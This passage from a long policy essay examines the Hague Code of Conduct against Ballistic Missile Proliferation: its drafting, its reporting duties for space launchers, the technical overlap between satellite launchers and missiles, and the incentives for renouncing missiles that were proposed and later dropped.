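# Space launch programmes and the peaceful-use objection to the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation

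## What does the Hague Code ask of states that launch rockets?

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (the Hague Code, or HCoC) is a voluntary agreement in which states promise to show restraint over ballistic missiles and to notify one another before they launch a rocket. Ninety-three states adopted it at The Hague in November 2002, and 145 now belong to it. Because the Code is a political commitment and not a treaty, its members are called subscribing states rather than parties, and a government that ignores it does not break any law.

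The Hague Code covers two kinds of rocket. A ballistic missile is a weapon whose payload coasts unpowered to a target on Earth after the engines stop. A space launch vehicle, or launcher, puts a payload into orbit. The promises of restraint apply only to missiles, but the reporting duties apply to both, and the text includes two warnings that a launcher programme can hide a missile programme. Several governments with their own rockets did not join, and some gave the Code's pairing of launchers with missiles as a reason. Their peaceful-use objection is that this pairing burdens or casts doubt on a state's right to use space technology for civilian purposes. Much of the objection's strength depends on the Code's exact wording.

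### The export-control group behind the Code

The Code grew out of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries founded in 1987 to slow the spread of rockets that could carry nuclear weapons. Like the Code, the MTCR is not a treaty. Its members agree on guidelines and a list of goods, and each member applies them through its own export licences. The guidelines are strictest for complete rockets that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Members start from a strong presumption against exporting these rockets, whether they are missiles or space launchers. Almost any rocket that can put a useful satellite into orbit meets this threshold, so a country that wanted to buy a launcher had to expect a refusal.

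Van Diepen (2022), in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*, credits this cut-off with helping to end Argentina's Condor missile, with Brazil's renunciation of military ballistic missiles in 1995 and with the stagnation of Libya's programme. He ran missile non-proliferation policy at the US State Department for much of the period, so he is not a neutral judge of how well it worked.

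As buyers saw it, the MTCR was a small group of states, several of which kept missiles and launchers themselves, that had decided which rockets everyone else could buy. Van Diepen notes the criticism that such a small group lacked legitimacy. Ahlström, in *Non-proliferation of ballistic missiles*, an account for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says that the MTCR had a poor reputation among non-members because of its "alleged 'discriminatory' nature". The word "alleged" is fair up to a point, since the members included Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, as well as a number of states with no missiles at all. But this mixed membership did little for non-members, which still had no say over the list.

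### How the members drafted it

By the late 1990s, missile technology was spreading despite export controls. North Korea and Chinese firms sold it without regard to the MTCR, and buyers were learning to build their own missiles. In August 1998 North Korea fired a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan. The following June the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, proposed a Global Control System for missiles, a rival to what became the Code. European members of the MTCR proposed other measures, including advance notice of launches and, from Britain, a politically binding code of conduct. Around mid-1999 the United States stopped opposing such schemes, which it had thought unrealistic, and in October the MTCR's annual meeting at Noordwijk in the Netherlands took them up.

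The MTCR's members knew they were an awkward choice to draft the code. Ahlström reports a worry that other states would judge the text by who had written it. The members went ahead partly because they had the technical knowledge, and partly because the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the usual forum, would have taken too long. Van Diepen adds that some states had tried hard to weaken export controls in the talks on chemical and biological weapons, and the members did not want a missile agreement to give anyone the same opening. The governments that wrote the launcher clauses had therefore already decided to leave their controls on launcher technology intact.

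A first draft was ready at the Helsinki meeting in October 2000. The Finnish chair sent it to non-members, who mostly replied in general terms, and in May 2001 Poland hosted a round table in Warsaw for 53 of them. In Ottawa in September 2001, the members approved a final draft and gave European Union states the task of seeking wider support. To keep control of the substance, the members also decided that any amendment would need consensus and that the code would be launched on a set date, whatever the state of the discussion.

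Ahlström calls these rules "reverse consensus" and the "guillotine", and describes both as new to multilateral arms control. In an ordinary consensus negotiation, one objector can block the whole text, but here the text stood unless everyone agreed to change it, so one objector could block only changes. Delaying would not have helped objectors either, because the EU had already committed itself to launching the code by the end of 2002. Ahlström concludes that the rules made the outcome look settled in advance.

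Eighty-six states met in Paris in February 2002 to discuss the draft. Some delegations objected that it stressed the technical similarities between launchers and missiles instead of distinguishing between the two. They said this could hold back civilian space programmes, and asked for stronger language on the right to peaceful uses of space. Ninety-six states attended a second meeting in Madrid in June. The Ottawa meeting had promised a "negotiating process open to all states on the basis of equality". Van Diepen calls the Paris and Madrid meetings negotiating sessions, but Ahlström says neither involved formal negotiation.

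Between the Ottawa and Hague meetings, the text gained a preamble with many references to the United Nations. France, which revised the draft after the Paris meeting, cut a section that had offered cooperation to states giving up missile or launcher programmes. The heading "Confidence building measures" became "Transparency measures", perhaps as a gesture to states that disliked such measures, though a later clause still uses the old name. All of these changes kept the pairing of launchers with missiles. Denmark, which held the EU presidency in the second half of 2002, consulted China, India, Israel and Egypt, among others, and then issued the final version.

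About 85 states attended the Code's launch on 25 and 26 November 2002, and eight more subscribed without attending. Van Diepen counts it as a success that states went from first discussion to a working agreement in three years. Ahlström wonders whether a longer and more open negotiation would have brought in some of the states that stayed away, though there is no way to test that now. Under the procedure used, a government with a complaint about launchers could voice it twice but had no means of forcing a change.

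### What the clauses require

The whole Code fills two pages in SIPRI's *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*. After the preamble come eight principles, five "general measures", a set of transparency measures and some rules on meetings. Set side by side, the duties for the two kinds of rocket look like this:

| Duty | Ballistic missiles | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
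| Restraint in development, testing and deployment | "Maximum possible", for missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction | None |
| Cuts in existing holdings | Where possible | None |
| Help to foreign programmes | No help to countries that might be building weapons of mass destruction in breach of their treaty obligations | "Vigilance" before helping any other country |
| Notice before each launch | Yes | Yes, with the same contents |
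| Annual declaration | Outline of policy | Outline of policy, plus land launch sites |
| Yearly count of launches, by class | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign observers at launch sites | No provision | Voluntary |

The largest difference is in the first two rows. No clause in the Code limits the number or size of the launchers a state may build, or how often they may fly, so a subscribing state with a purely civilian programme doesn't have to reduce or restrain it.

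Before each rocket launch, a subscribing state has to notify the other subscribing states of the rocket's generic class, the time window, the launch area and the planned direction. "Generic class" is a loose term. A presentation by the Code's secretariat in the Austrian foreign ministry, *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Peitl, 2016), gives intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles as examples of a class, and for a space rocket simply "SLV", for space launch vehicle. The notice need not describe the satellite, the engines or the guidance system. States upload the notices to an online platform that Austria runs. Membership costs nothing, and a state joins by sending Austria a diplomatic note.

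Each subscribing state also makes a yearly declaration of its policies and reports how many launches it made the previous year. Van Diepen explains that the drafters wrote "policies" rather than "programmes" so that countries with no rockets would have something to declare. The text is stricter with launchers than with missiles on one small point. The launcher declaration is to include an outline of land launch sites, whereas for missiles the sites appear only as an example of what openness "might be". But the launcher declaration is subject to commercial confidentiality and covers only expendable launchers. In 2002 the word "expendable" excluded the American space shuttle. Partly reusable rockets now carry much of the world's launch traffic, and the text does not settle whether they count as expendable. The duty to give notice before a launch is not limited to expendable launchers.

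The Code asks states to consider inviting foreign observers to their space launch sites, and each state decides how much the observers may see. This is the only measure that applies to space launchers alone. It can be read as a mark of suspicion or as a chance for a civilian programme to show that it is civilian. Either way, it imposes no practical burden, because states don't have to invite anyone.

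The reporting duties are light. The wording around them gives the objection more support, because the Code recognises a right to use space but attaches a warning to nearly every mention of launchers. One principle says that states "should not be excluded" from the benefits that peaceful uses of space bring, but adds that in pursuing them they "must not contribute" to the spread of missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. Under the next principle, launcher programmes "should not be used to conceal Ballistic Missile programmes". Subscribing states also agree to abide by three UN space treaties and confirm their commitment to a 1996 UN declaration on space cooperation, which gives particular weight to the needs of developing countries.

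The Code's strongest clause on space launchers asks subscribing states to exercise "the necessary vigilance" when they consider assisting a launcher programme "in any other country", because such a programme may conceal a missile programme. The parallel clause on missiles rules out help altogether, but only to countries that might be building weapons of mass destruction in breach of international norms and their own obligations. Ahlström points out that India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and so were not in breach of it, which seems to leave subscribing states free under that clause to assist those countries' missile programmes. He attributes this to a wish to let such states join the Code. The vigilance clause still covers launcher programmes in all three countries.

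The harder it is to separate launcher technology from missile technology, the more the vigilance clause restricts a recipient. Ahlström thinks there is little room to cooperate on launchers without also passing on something useful for missiles. If he is right, a supplier who took the clause literally would seldom help anyone. However, the Code leaves that judgement to the supplier, and a friendly government can quickly satisfy itself that its help is acceptable. The burden falls on countries that want foreign help with a launcher, and they cannot avoid it by refusing to join the Code, because "any other country" includes non-subscribers.

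The Code says that carrying out its transparency measures "does not serve as justification for the programmes" that they cover. Some MTCR members had feared that a worrying state would join, file its notices and then present its missiles as approved. Ahlström finds this logic debatable because no general rule makes missiles unjustified in the first place. The effect is even stranger for space launchers, which the sentence also covers. A space agency can report every flight for twenty years, and this will not count under the Code as evidence in the agency's favour.

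### What the Code leaves out

The MTCR's members ruled out a treaty at the start. In Ottawa they removed any phrase from the draft that might suggest legal intent, and the subscribing states later sent the Code to the United Nations for information only, without registering it as a treaty. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, welcomed it as a "voluntary, non-legally binding instrument" in a statement that appears in the Acronym Institute's *Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct Launching Conference, The Hague, November 25-26*. Russia subscribed on the understanding that a binding agreement would follow, but none has. In *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct*, Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, told the subscribing states in May that there are still "no treaty-based limits on the proliferation, acquisition or use of missiles".

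The Code also has no verification system. A treaty would have needed inspections or something similar, which the drafters expected to be hard to agree on. The closest the Code comes is a line that lets the annual meeting set up a mechanism for the "voluntary resolution of questions" about declarations or programmes. The meeting takes every decision by consensus, so a state under suspicion could block any decision it opposed.

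The Code also doesn't define the rockets it covers. Ahlström says that the drafters judged it politically impossible to borrow the MTCR's 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, the natural choice, and feared that a detailed definition would become "a trap for the innocent and a signpost to the guilty". As a result, it is uncertain whether the Code covers sounding rockets, which carry instruments into the upper atmosphere. The lack of a definition avoids a threshold that would have singled out every serious space launcher, but it also leaves small programmes without a limit below which they can be sure the Code doesn't apply to them.

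The Code does not cover cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, with wings and an engine, even though they can carry the same warheads as ballistic missiles. The drafters left them out to save time. A state could therefore build nuclear-armed cruise missiles without any obligation under the Code, while a neighbour with a rocket for launching weather satellites would have to give notice of every flight.

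Even the promises that remain have exceptions. At the Code's launch, the American delegate, John Bolton, said that the United States took "maximum possible restraint" to place no limit on what its national security required, and that in wartime it reserved the right to launch both missiles and space launchers without notice. On that reading, the missile clauses required little of a state that already had the missiles it wanted. A government considering whether to join could reasonably have noticed that the commitment to restraint was loosely defined, while the reporting requirements for space launchers were fairly specific.

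### Who has subscribed

The Code's membership grew from 93 states in November 2002 to 101 by the start of 2003 and 138 by 2016. Growth has evidently stalled, since the UN General Assembly's draft resolution *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2024) gives 145 in October 2024, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) gives the same number in August 2026. Some press reports give 140.

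From the start, which states stayed out has mattered more than how many joined. China, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria declined to join in 2002, as did Brazil, the only MTCR member to do so. Ahlström observes that, apart from Libya, most of the states whose participation was especially desirable did not join. Bolton said he did not mind, because it was better to know who was prepared to live by the terms. India subscribed in 2016. Iraq, which was not invited in 2002, is now a subscriber and co-sponsored the 2024 resolution. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026) names China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan as still outside. The German Federal Foreign Office's *List of HCoC Subscribing States* (2016) includes neither Brazil nor Egypt. The absent states gave different reasons, and for several of them space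 was not the main one.

More states support the Code in the General Assembly than subscribe to it, and some evidently vote for it each time without subscribing. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Key documents about the HCoC* records 161 states in favour of the first resolution in 2004 and 167 in favour in 2022, with two against and nine abstaining. The 2024 text invites states with launchers or missiles to join "bearing in mind the right to use space for peaceful purposes", a small concession to the objection that does not change the Code. The subject is on the Assembly's agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026.

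In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific, having told several governments in the region only hours before. On 11 August the United States and forty other countries called at the Conference on Disarmament for at least 24 hours' notice of both missile tests and space launches. According to Gokce (2026), in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*, the Chinese ambassador replied that geopolitical calculation should not "hijack" his country's goodwill in giving notice. China had no obligation under the Code to give any, since it had never subscribed. All 41 countries that made the call had subscribed, but the Code sets no deadline for notices, so even they do not formally owe one another 24 hours' warning.

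## How far is a space launcher the same thing as a ballistic missile?

Governments never settled how much a satellite launcher and a ballistic missile have in common, although the Code's vigilance clause depends on the answer. Ahlström reports that during the drafting some states considered the two more or less technically equivalent. Others saw a discernible difference and thought one country could help another with a launcher for peaceful purposes. The engineering supports a position between these views. Most of a launcher's parts, and all of its speed, would be useful in a long-range missile, but a missile that an army could rely on also needs equipment that satellite launches neither use nor test.

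### What the two rockets share

Launchers and ballistic missiles work the same way. Each carries its fuel and the oxidiser to burn it, and most drop their stages as they run empty. The engines stop within minutes, and the payload coasts into orbit or towards its target.

Launchers and missiles therefore share much of their hardware. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that studies the spread of weapons, says in *Long Range Missiles* that the same engine can power either rocket. Brockmann and Schiller say in a background paper for SIPRI that launchers of all sizes use many of the same major components as missiles, or very similar ones. SIPRI (2024) mapped the start-ups in the field and concluded that makers of commercial launchers bring together most of the know-how, parts, equipment and materials that a missile requires.

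Designers can also plan from the start for a system to be both a launcher and a missile. *The Rise of Small Launchers* (Maire, 2024) gives the example of fractional orbital bombardment, a Cold War scheme to put a warhead into orbit and brake it so that it fell on its target before completing a circuit.

Trained people may matter as much as hardware. In the 1960s the Indian engineer A. P. J. Abdul Kalam trained in the United States and visited the centres behind the Scout, a small American satellite launcher. The Wisconsin Project's *Indian Missiles* describes the SLV-3, the rocket he then built in India, as a carbon copy of the Scout, and says that NASA helped him by supplying unclassified technical reports. Kalam later ran India's missile programme.

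In the United States, skills passed from missile work to the space programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How USAF's Missile Program Helped the Nation off the Pad* (1964) quotes Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert, who credited missile work with the "technology and management skill underpinning the total national space effort". People who have learned to manage a large rocket project can use that skill on another, whatever its payload.

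### What a missile needs besides

A table in *Space Power Interests* (Hayes, 1997) lists the requirements for each route to a long-range missile. A state that builds its own from the beginning must master propulsion, guidance, control, structures and materials, and it needs scientists, laboratories and a test range. A state that already makes or buys launchers needs to add only a re-entry vehicle, heat shields, and tracking and control. Hayes counts the warhead separately.

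A re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries a warhead back down through the atmosphere, is difficult to build. At intercontinental range it meets the air at about seven kilometres per second, and without a heat shield the warhead would burn up. An ordinary satellite launch gives engineers no practice with re-entry, because the satellite stays in orbit.

A missile also has to work on demand. Brockmann and Schiller point out that a large expert team can spend months or years preparing a space launch and then wait for perfect weather. A few soldiers should be able to fire a missile at any time, possibly while under attack. An army needs many missiles, built in advance and stored for years, so it needs serial production and a long test programme. A space agency can build one rocket for one mission and change the design for the next. A failed launch loses the agency money and some reputation, but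 a failed missile could affect the course of a war.

Size matters too, because an army has to hide or protect its missiles until it uses them. In *U.S. Space Aid to India*, Speier warned in 2006 that India might turn its PSLV satellite launcher into an intercontinental missile called Surya. By his account, the missile would have had solid-fuel stages 2.8 metres across and weighed up to 275 tonnes, more than any other intercontinental missile. It would have been difficult to conceal or to put in a hardened shelter. If India had added an upper stage that burned super-cold liquid propellants, the missile would also have taken a long time to prepare for launch. Speier concluded that the Surya would be useful only for striking first and would tempt an enemy to destroy it in a crisis. He meant this as a reason for alarm, but the same weaknesses might lead a competent general staff to decide against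 building such a missile.

Launcher designers put much of their effort into features that a missile can do without. *Ballistic-missile Proliferation and the Rise of Middle Eastern Space Programmes* (Sheldon, 2024), a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), lists reusability, precise placement in orbit and the release of several satellites from one rocket. Speier disagrees about the last, arguing that the technology for releasing and orienting satellites could help a state put several warheads on one missile.

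### How fast each rocket has to fly

Speed is the part of the comparison that arithmetic can settle. Imagine an Earth with no air and no rotation, and a rocket whose engines stop close to the ground. From that moment, which engineers call burnout, the payload follows part of an ellipse, with the centre of the Earth at one focus. Many ellipses join the launch point to the target, some flat and some steep. The one that needs the least speed has its second focus halfway along the straight line that runs through the Earth from launch point to target. That geometry gives the least burnout speed, v:

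v² = (μ/R) · 2 sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2))

Here R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres, and μ is its gravitational parameter (its mass times the gravitational constant), about 398,600 km³/s². The angle φ is the range divided by R, in radians. For a range of 10,000 kilometres, φ is 1.57 and sin(φ/2) is 0.707, so v is 7.2 kilometres per second. The table gives the speed for that range and for the boundaries between the American range classes, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists them. Its speed for low orbit comes from Brockmann and Schiller.

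| Task | Speed at burnout | Angle above the horizontal | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km, the limit of short range | 3.0 km/s | 43° | 240 km |
| 3,000 km, where intermediate range begins | 4.9 km/s | 38° | 660 km |
| 5,500 km, where intercontinental range begins | 6.1 km/s | 33° | 1,040 km |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | 23° | 1,320 km |
| Circular orbit at 160 km | 7.8 km/s | 0° | 160 km |

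Height does not distinguish a space launcher from a ballistic missile. A missile with a range of only 1,000 kilometres climbs higher than the lowest satellites, and an intercontinental one climbs several times higher. A satellite stays up because it moves fast enough parallel to the ground, so a launcher must be flying level when its burn ends, whereas a missile is still pointing well above the horizon.

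A long-range missile must reach almost the same speed as a space launcher. A kilogram that flies 10,000 kilometres needs about 85 per cent of the kinetic energy of a kilogram in low orbit. As the range approaches half the Earth's circumference, the required speed approaches 7.9 kilometres per second, the speed of a satellite orbiting just above the surface. A rocket that has put a payload into orbit could therefore have sent the same payload any distance on Earth if its engines had stopped earlier. A short-range missile is far from being a launcher, since a kilogram that flies 1,000 kilometres needs only 15 per cent of the kinetic energy of one in low orbit.

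The formula leaves out air drag, which slows the rocket on the way up, and the part of the engines' thrust that goes into holding the rocket up against gravity. Together these losses commonly add between one and two kilometres per second to the speed the engines must supply, for both launchers and long-range missiles. The formula also ignores the height at which real engines stop, which is well above the ground, and the Earth's rotation. The rotation gives an eastward launch from the equator an extra 0.46 kilometres per second, and it moves the target while the warhead is in flight. These effects do not change the order of the figures in the table.

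The lack of a term for weight is more serious, because a rocket that can orbit a small satellite can't necessarily carry a heavy warhead across an ocean. The SLV-3 could place only 40 kilograms in low orbit. But a rocket needs less speed to reach a shorter range, so it can carry a heavier load. Mistry, writing on India's space programme, judged that the satellites the SLV-3 could lift were too light to have much military or commercial value, but that the rocket could still be used as an intermediate-range missile.

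The numbers show that a country's launcher has enough energy for a long-range missile, but not whether a warhead would survive the descent or land near its target. Accuracy is difficult because small errors grow over a long flight. On the 10,000-kilometre path in the table, an error of one metre per second at burnout moves the point of impact by about six kilometres. The same error in launching a satellite raises or lowers the far side of its orbit by about three kilometres, which most missions can tolerate. Brockmann and Schiller say that launchers have traditionally had less need for accuracy, and the SLV-3 flew with "open loop" guidance, which follows a set programme without correcting for errors along the way.

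### Conversions in both directions

Most conversions have turned missiles into launchers. *The HCoC and Space* (Maitre and Brillatz-Moreau, 2022) traces both the American and the Soviet programmes to the German V2 missile of the Second World War. On 21 August 1957 the Soviet Union flew the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October a rocket derived from it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Atlas missile put the American astronaut John Glenn into orbit in 1962. Speier recalls that when someone asked President Kennedy how that Atlas differed from one aimed at the Soviet Union, Kennedy answered with a pun, "Attitude", which in rocketry means the direction a vehicle points.

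China and France did the same. The Heritage Foundation's *The Real World* says China developed its first launcher, the Long March 1, from the DF-4 missile, and describes the later Long March 2C as a civilian clone of the DF-5, an intercontinental missile. France built its Diamant launcher, which reached orbit in 1965, with stages and components from its missile work. Speier adds Britain to the list. Turning a missile into a launcher is easy partly because, as the table shows, a long-range missile is already close to orbital speed, and a lighter payload or a small extra stage can make up the difference. The converted rocket also no longer needs a heat shield and can wait for good weather.

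India instead used part of a space launcher in a missile. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India's Missiles*, the first stage of the SLV-3, a 23-metre launcher with four solid-fuel stages, was about nine metres long and later became the first stage of the Agni missile. The SLV-3 first put a satellite into orbit in 1980, and the Agni first flew in 1989. India at first called the Agni a "technology demonstrator". By the time Speier wrote, the name Agni covered three missiles with ranges of about 700, 2,000 and 3,000 kilometres.

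Israel is a less certain case. The National's *Iranian military satellite launchers can be retooled to handle ballistic missiles*, reporting on an IISS study, says that both India and Israel have converted solid-fuel launchers into missiles, and that no military has yet done so with a liquid-fuel launcher. But in the Wisconsin Project's *How Far Can Israel’s Missiles Fly*, American officials say that the first two stages of the Shavit launcher are the Jericho-II nuclear missile, which suggests that the missile came first. One of them called the Jericho-II a Shavit with a warhead in place of the upper stage. An Israeli analyst replied that the Shavit "only flies vertically" and so is not a missile. That can't be literally true, since a rocket that flew only vertically could not put anything into orbit. Whichever came first, the two rockets clearly share a body.

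Two other findings seem to contradict these cases, but mostly because of what each writer counts as a conversion. Brockmann and Schiller write that no launcher has ever been used directly as a missile, and Maire knows of no small launcher that anyone has converted into one, even in North Korea or Iran. The SLV-3 was certainly small, since Brockmann and Schiller count any launcher that lifts up to 500 kilograms as a "micro launcher". But India took one stage of the SLV-3, and the experience of building it, and designed a new missile around them, rather than putting a warhead on the finished launcher. The Indian precedent is the relevant one for a government deciding whether to sell a rocket motor abroad, because the buyer may need only the motor.

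### Whether launcher programmes speed up missiles

Speier saw no meaningful distinction between India's civilian and military rocket programmes, and he wanted the United States to stay away from Indian launchers altogether, even as a paying customer. He argued that engineers who help another country find out why its launchers fail can make its missiles more reliable too, even if nobody hands over a missile design. He cited American satellite launches in China as a case where this happened. Better guidance and lighter materials would also improve the missiles, and launch fees would pay for more rocket development.

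Sheldon thinks launchers and missiles have "largely decoupled" in most countries, with Iran and North Korea as the notable exceptions. Commercial firms now drive much of launcher development. They work with foreign partners, which makes a secret weapons project harder to run, and they design for low cost and repeated use. Any country that wants a satellite in orbit can buy a launch, so it has less need for its own rocket than before. Sheldon grants that the spread of launcher parts could make missiles easier to build, but he thinks these changes outweigh that risk in most places.

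Speier's main example, India's Surya missile, looks weaker now than when he wrote. He relied on two decades of reports that India was developing it, and conceded that India might not have made a final decision to build it. Eighteen years later, Sheldon does not include India among his exceptions. But the Agni exists, and later events have not weakened Speier's account of it.

Sheldon gives export controls, including the MTCR, part of the credit for keeping commercial space technology out of missiles. If he is right, the separation he describes results partly from the restrictions that objectors dislike, as well as from technical differences between launchers and missiles. No one can be sure how much of it would survive without those restrictions.

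New small launchers also fit his account less well than large reusable ones do. Brockmann and Schiller describe companies that want to launch satellites at short notice, using solid-fuel rockets that travel on a truck or in shipping containers and need little equipment at the launch site, all of which armies also want from a missile. They counted about 117 projects for small and micro launchers in 26 countries, and Maire put the number of small-launcher programmes at around 178 by 2023. Many of these projects will fail, and their engineers will then look for new jobs and their assets will go on sale. Brockmann and Raju (2022), in *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry*, conclude that the new commercial space industry is worsening existing proliferation risks.

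Brockmann and Schiller think the likely danger is that a state with a missile programme already under way will hit a technical obstacle and get the missing part or knowledge from a launcher company. They consider this more likely than someone firing a satellite launcher at a city. The state might pose as a customer with a civilian space programme, or invest in the company and ask to see its technology. This worry is narrower than Speier's and seems better supported. It also concerns the sale of particular items, whereas the Code's vigilance clause covers assistance to a whole programme.

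Maire observes that past fears about launchers turning into missiles have not come true, though he still thinks a few of the new programmes deserve watching. Others are much more alarmed about particular countries, as Kasapoglu is about Iran in *Tehran Reloads*. It is hard to say how much time a launcher programme generally saves in developing a missile. India is the clearest case, but we cannot compare it with an India that built the Agni without the SLV-3. States can also acquire missiles without a launcher programme. Hayes's table includes buying one outright, which requires little more than a competent military.

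### What an observer can tell from outside

A rocket's propellant is only a weak clue to whether it is a missile or a launcher. Solid fuel suits a missile because it is ready to burn at any time. Liquid fuel suits a launcher because it gives more energy and better control of thrust, though crews normally have to load it before launch. Barré and Maitre (2021) say in *The HCoC and Space* that an observer could use this difference as an indicator in the 1980s, but that North Korea has since built intercontinental missiles with liquid fuel. The indicator was never very reliable, since the R-7 missile burned liquid fuel and the SLV-3 launcher burned solid fuel. Liquid fuel is also a poor sign of peaceful intent in a new programme, because states have often started with liquid-fuel missiles before moving on to solid ones (Nonproliferation eLearning, *The technical side of missiles*).

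Other signs that distinguish launchers from missiles are becoming less reliable. Factories used to build missiles in series and launchers to order, but in 2018 the New Zealand company Rocket Lab reached orbit with what Barré and Maitre call the first mass-produced launcher. A large fixed pad and weeks of visible preparation once suggested a satellite launch. Some commercial companies now aim to launch satellites without either, and Iran's Safir launcher lifts off from the same type of mobile vehicle as two of the country's missiles.

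A rocket's flight path can distinguish a satellite launch from a missile test if the rocket flies for long enough. Launchers and missiles both climb steeply at first, so an early failure can leave the rocket's purpose unclear. After North Korea's Taepodong-2 broke up soon after lift-off in 2006, analysts disagreed about whether it had been a missile test or an attempted satellite launch, according to The Space Review. If the rocket had reached final burnout, its speed and angle would have shown whether the payload was going into orbit or coming back down.

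Even a complete track shows only what that flight was for. Maire points out that launchers also make suborbital flights, in which the payload comes back down along a ballistic path, and considers these the best proof that conversion is possible. Even a launch that puts a satellite into orbit gives engineers data on engines, staging and guidance that they could use in a missile. But it can't test a warhead's re-entry, so a payload that survives a fast descent to a chosen point is a much stronger sign of a weapon than a satellite in orbit.

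Brockmann and Schiller are more hopeful than Barré and Maitre about telling launchers from missiles. They hold that the engineering choices in a rocket under development can reveal which of the two its makers intend. Barré and Maitre say this is getting harder because launch preparations are becoming more alike, and they want states to declare their intentions clearly before a launch. The two views are compatible because they rest on different evidence. An analyst with drawings, test records and access to the hardware can look for design features that only an army would pay for, while one with satellite photographs of a truck and a rocket has much less evidence.

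The Code provides little information about a rocket's hardware, which is the better evidence of whether it is a space launcher or a ballistic missile. Other states can use radar to check a flight against its pre-launch notice, but the notice need not describe the hardware. Foreign specialists could see the rocket itself only if the launching state voluntarily let them visit the launch site.

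## What was offered to states that gave up their missiles, and why was it dropped?

Under the Hague Code, states agree to be open about their rockets and get almost nothing in exchange. Van Diepen recalls that incentives for giving up ballistic missiles were "quite prominent" in the MTCR's first discussions, and the first draft had a short section on them. By November 2002, only a vague sentence in the preamble remained. This matters to the peaceful-use objection because the help discussed was often a cheap launch into orbit, and a state might have had to scrap its own launcher to get it.

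### Russia's larger offer

The most generous proposal came from Russia. Yeltsin's Global Control System (GCS) of June 1999 would have combined nearly every measure against missile proliferation in one scheme. According to Pikayev (2001), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Global Control System*, the scheme included the MTCR, a code of conduct, advance notice of launches, an international data centre and a coordinating body. Export controls made missiles harder to get but did nothing about the reasons for wanting them, which Pikayev took to be technological development and security. Russia therefore also proposed a system of incentives and a system of security assurances.

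Pikayev suggested that MTCR countries could launch satellites at a discount for non-members that had abandoned their missile programmes. He cited Britain as a precedent, since it gave up its own missiles in the early 1960s and turned to satellites. Britain is an awkward example, though, because it then bought American missiles to replace the one it had cancelled.

In *Incentives and Security Guarantees*, a paper for the second GCS meeting in Moscow, the Russian arms-control expert Abrosimov (2001) made more detailed proposals. He suggested an international fund to pay for commercial launches on other countries' rockets, and said Russia could provide them. States that gave up missiles might also receive technology and instruments, to make up for the industrial skills that a missile programme brings. His proposed security guarantees ranged from a promise not to fire missiles at such a state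 to UN peacekeepers defending it with anti-missile weapons.

In return, Russia wanted states to renounce missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, but not space launchers. Fedorov (2002), in *The Global Control System and the International Code of Conduct*, counts help with peaceful space programmes among the rewards, and Abrosimov insisted that no incentive should infringe a country's right to pursue space activities. This was much closer to what the objectors wanted than anything in the Code. But the offer was so generous partly because, as Fedorov notes, the GCS paid no special attention to the risk of a launcher programme concealing a missile, which troubled the Code's drafters. Abrosimov conceded that nobody yet had reliable criteria for telling the two apart.

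Abrosimov also saw that the rewards could backfire, because a government might start a missile programme in the hope of being paid to stop. Incentives would then become "anti-incentives". He asked how anyone would verify that a state had ended its programme and could not revive it. He had no answer to either problem, and both applied equally to the MTCR's own drafts.

The United States liked the proposals for transparency and saw potential benefits in the incentives, but called the incentives "infeasible", according to *The MTCR and the Future of Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation* (Smith, 2001). Pikayev says that American officials suspected Russia of trying to undermine the MTCR and block American missile defences. The suspicion about missile defences was reasonable, since Fedorov quotes a Russian Foreign Ministry official who presented the GCS as an alternative to a national missile defence.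 The United States stayed away from both Moscow meetings, although its closest allies attended.

In July 2000 the two governments nevertheless promised to work on a mechanism combining the Russian plan, an American proposal for a code and the MTCR. Seventy-one states, including North Korea, attended the second Moscow meeting in February 2001. Nothing followed, and by 2003 the Acronym Institute judged that Russia had shelved the plan for the time being.

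### From "incentives" to a line in the preamble

Disarmament Diplomacy's *Preventing Missile Proliferation* (2001) printed the draft that the MTCR's members agreed at Helsinki in October 2000. The draft had one sentence under the heading "Incentives". Subscribing states would consider providing incentives, "on a voluntary and case-by-case basis", to other subscribing states that eliminated their "existing ballistic missile and/or space launch vehicle programmes, as appropriate", and undertook to forgo such programmes in future.

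The sentence required suppliers only to consider helping and did not specify what the help might be. The recipient, by contrast, had to join the Code, close an existing programme and promise never to start another. A state that had never built a rocket had nothing to eliminate and so could expect no reward, which could produce Abrosimov's anti-incentives.

At Ottawa in September 2001 the members changed "incentives" to "cooperation". Fedorov reproduces the new wording, and *Rules for the Road?* (Smith 2002) compares the Ottawa draft with the Helsinki one. Subscribing states would now "resolve to consider engaging" in "co-operative measures" with states that met the same conditions as before. Under two added sentences, a state wanting help would have to request it from another that was "willing and able to provide it", and the form of the help would depend on what the first state requested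 and what the second could offer.

Smith concluded that these additions separated incentives from the Code entirely. Membership might be a condition for receiving help, but the states concerned would arrange the help between themselves. The Helsinki text had already let suppliers decide each case, so the change was perhaps smaller than he suggests. The Ottawa text did, however, rule out reading the incentives as a joint offer by the subscribing states.

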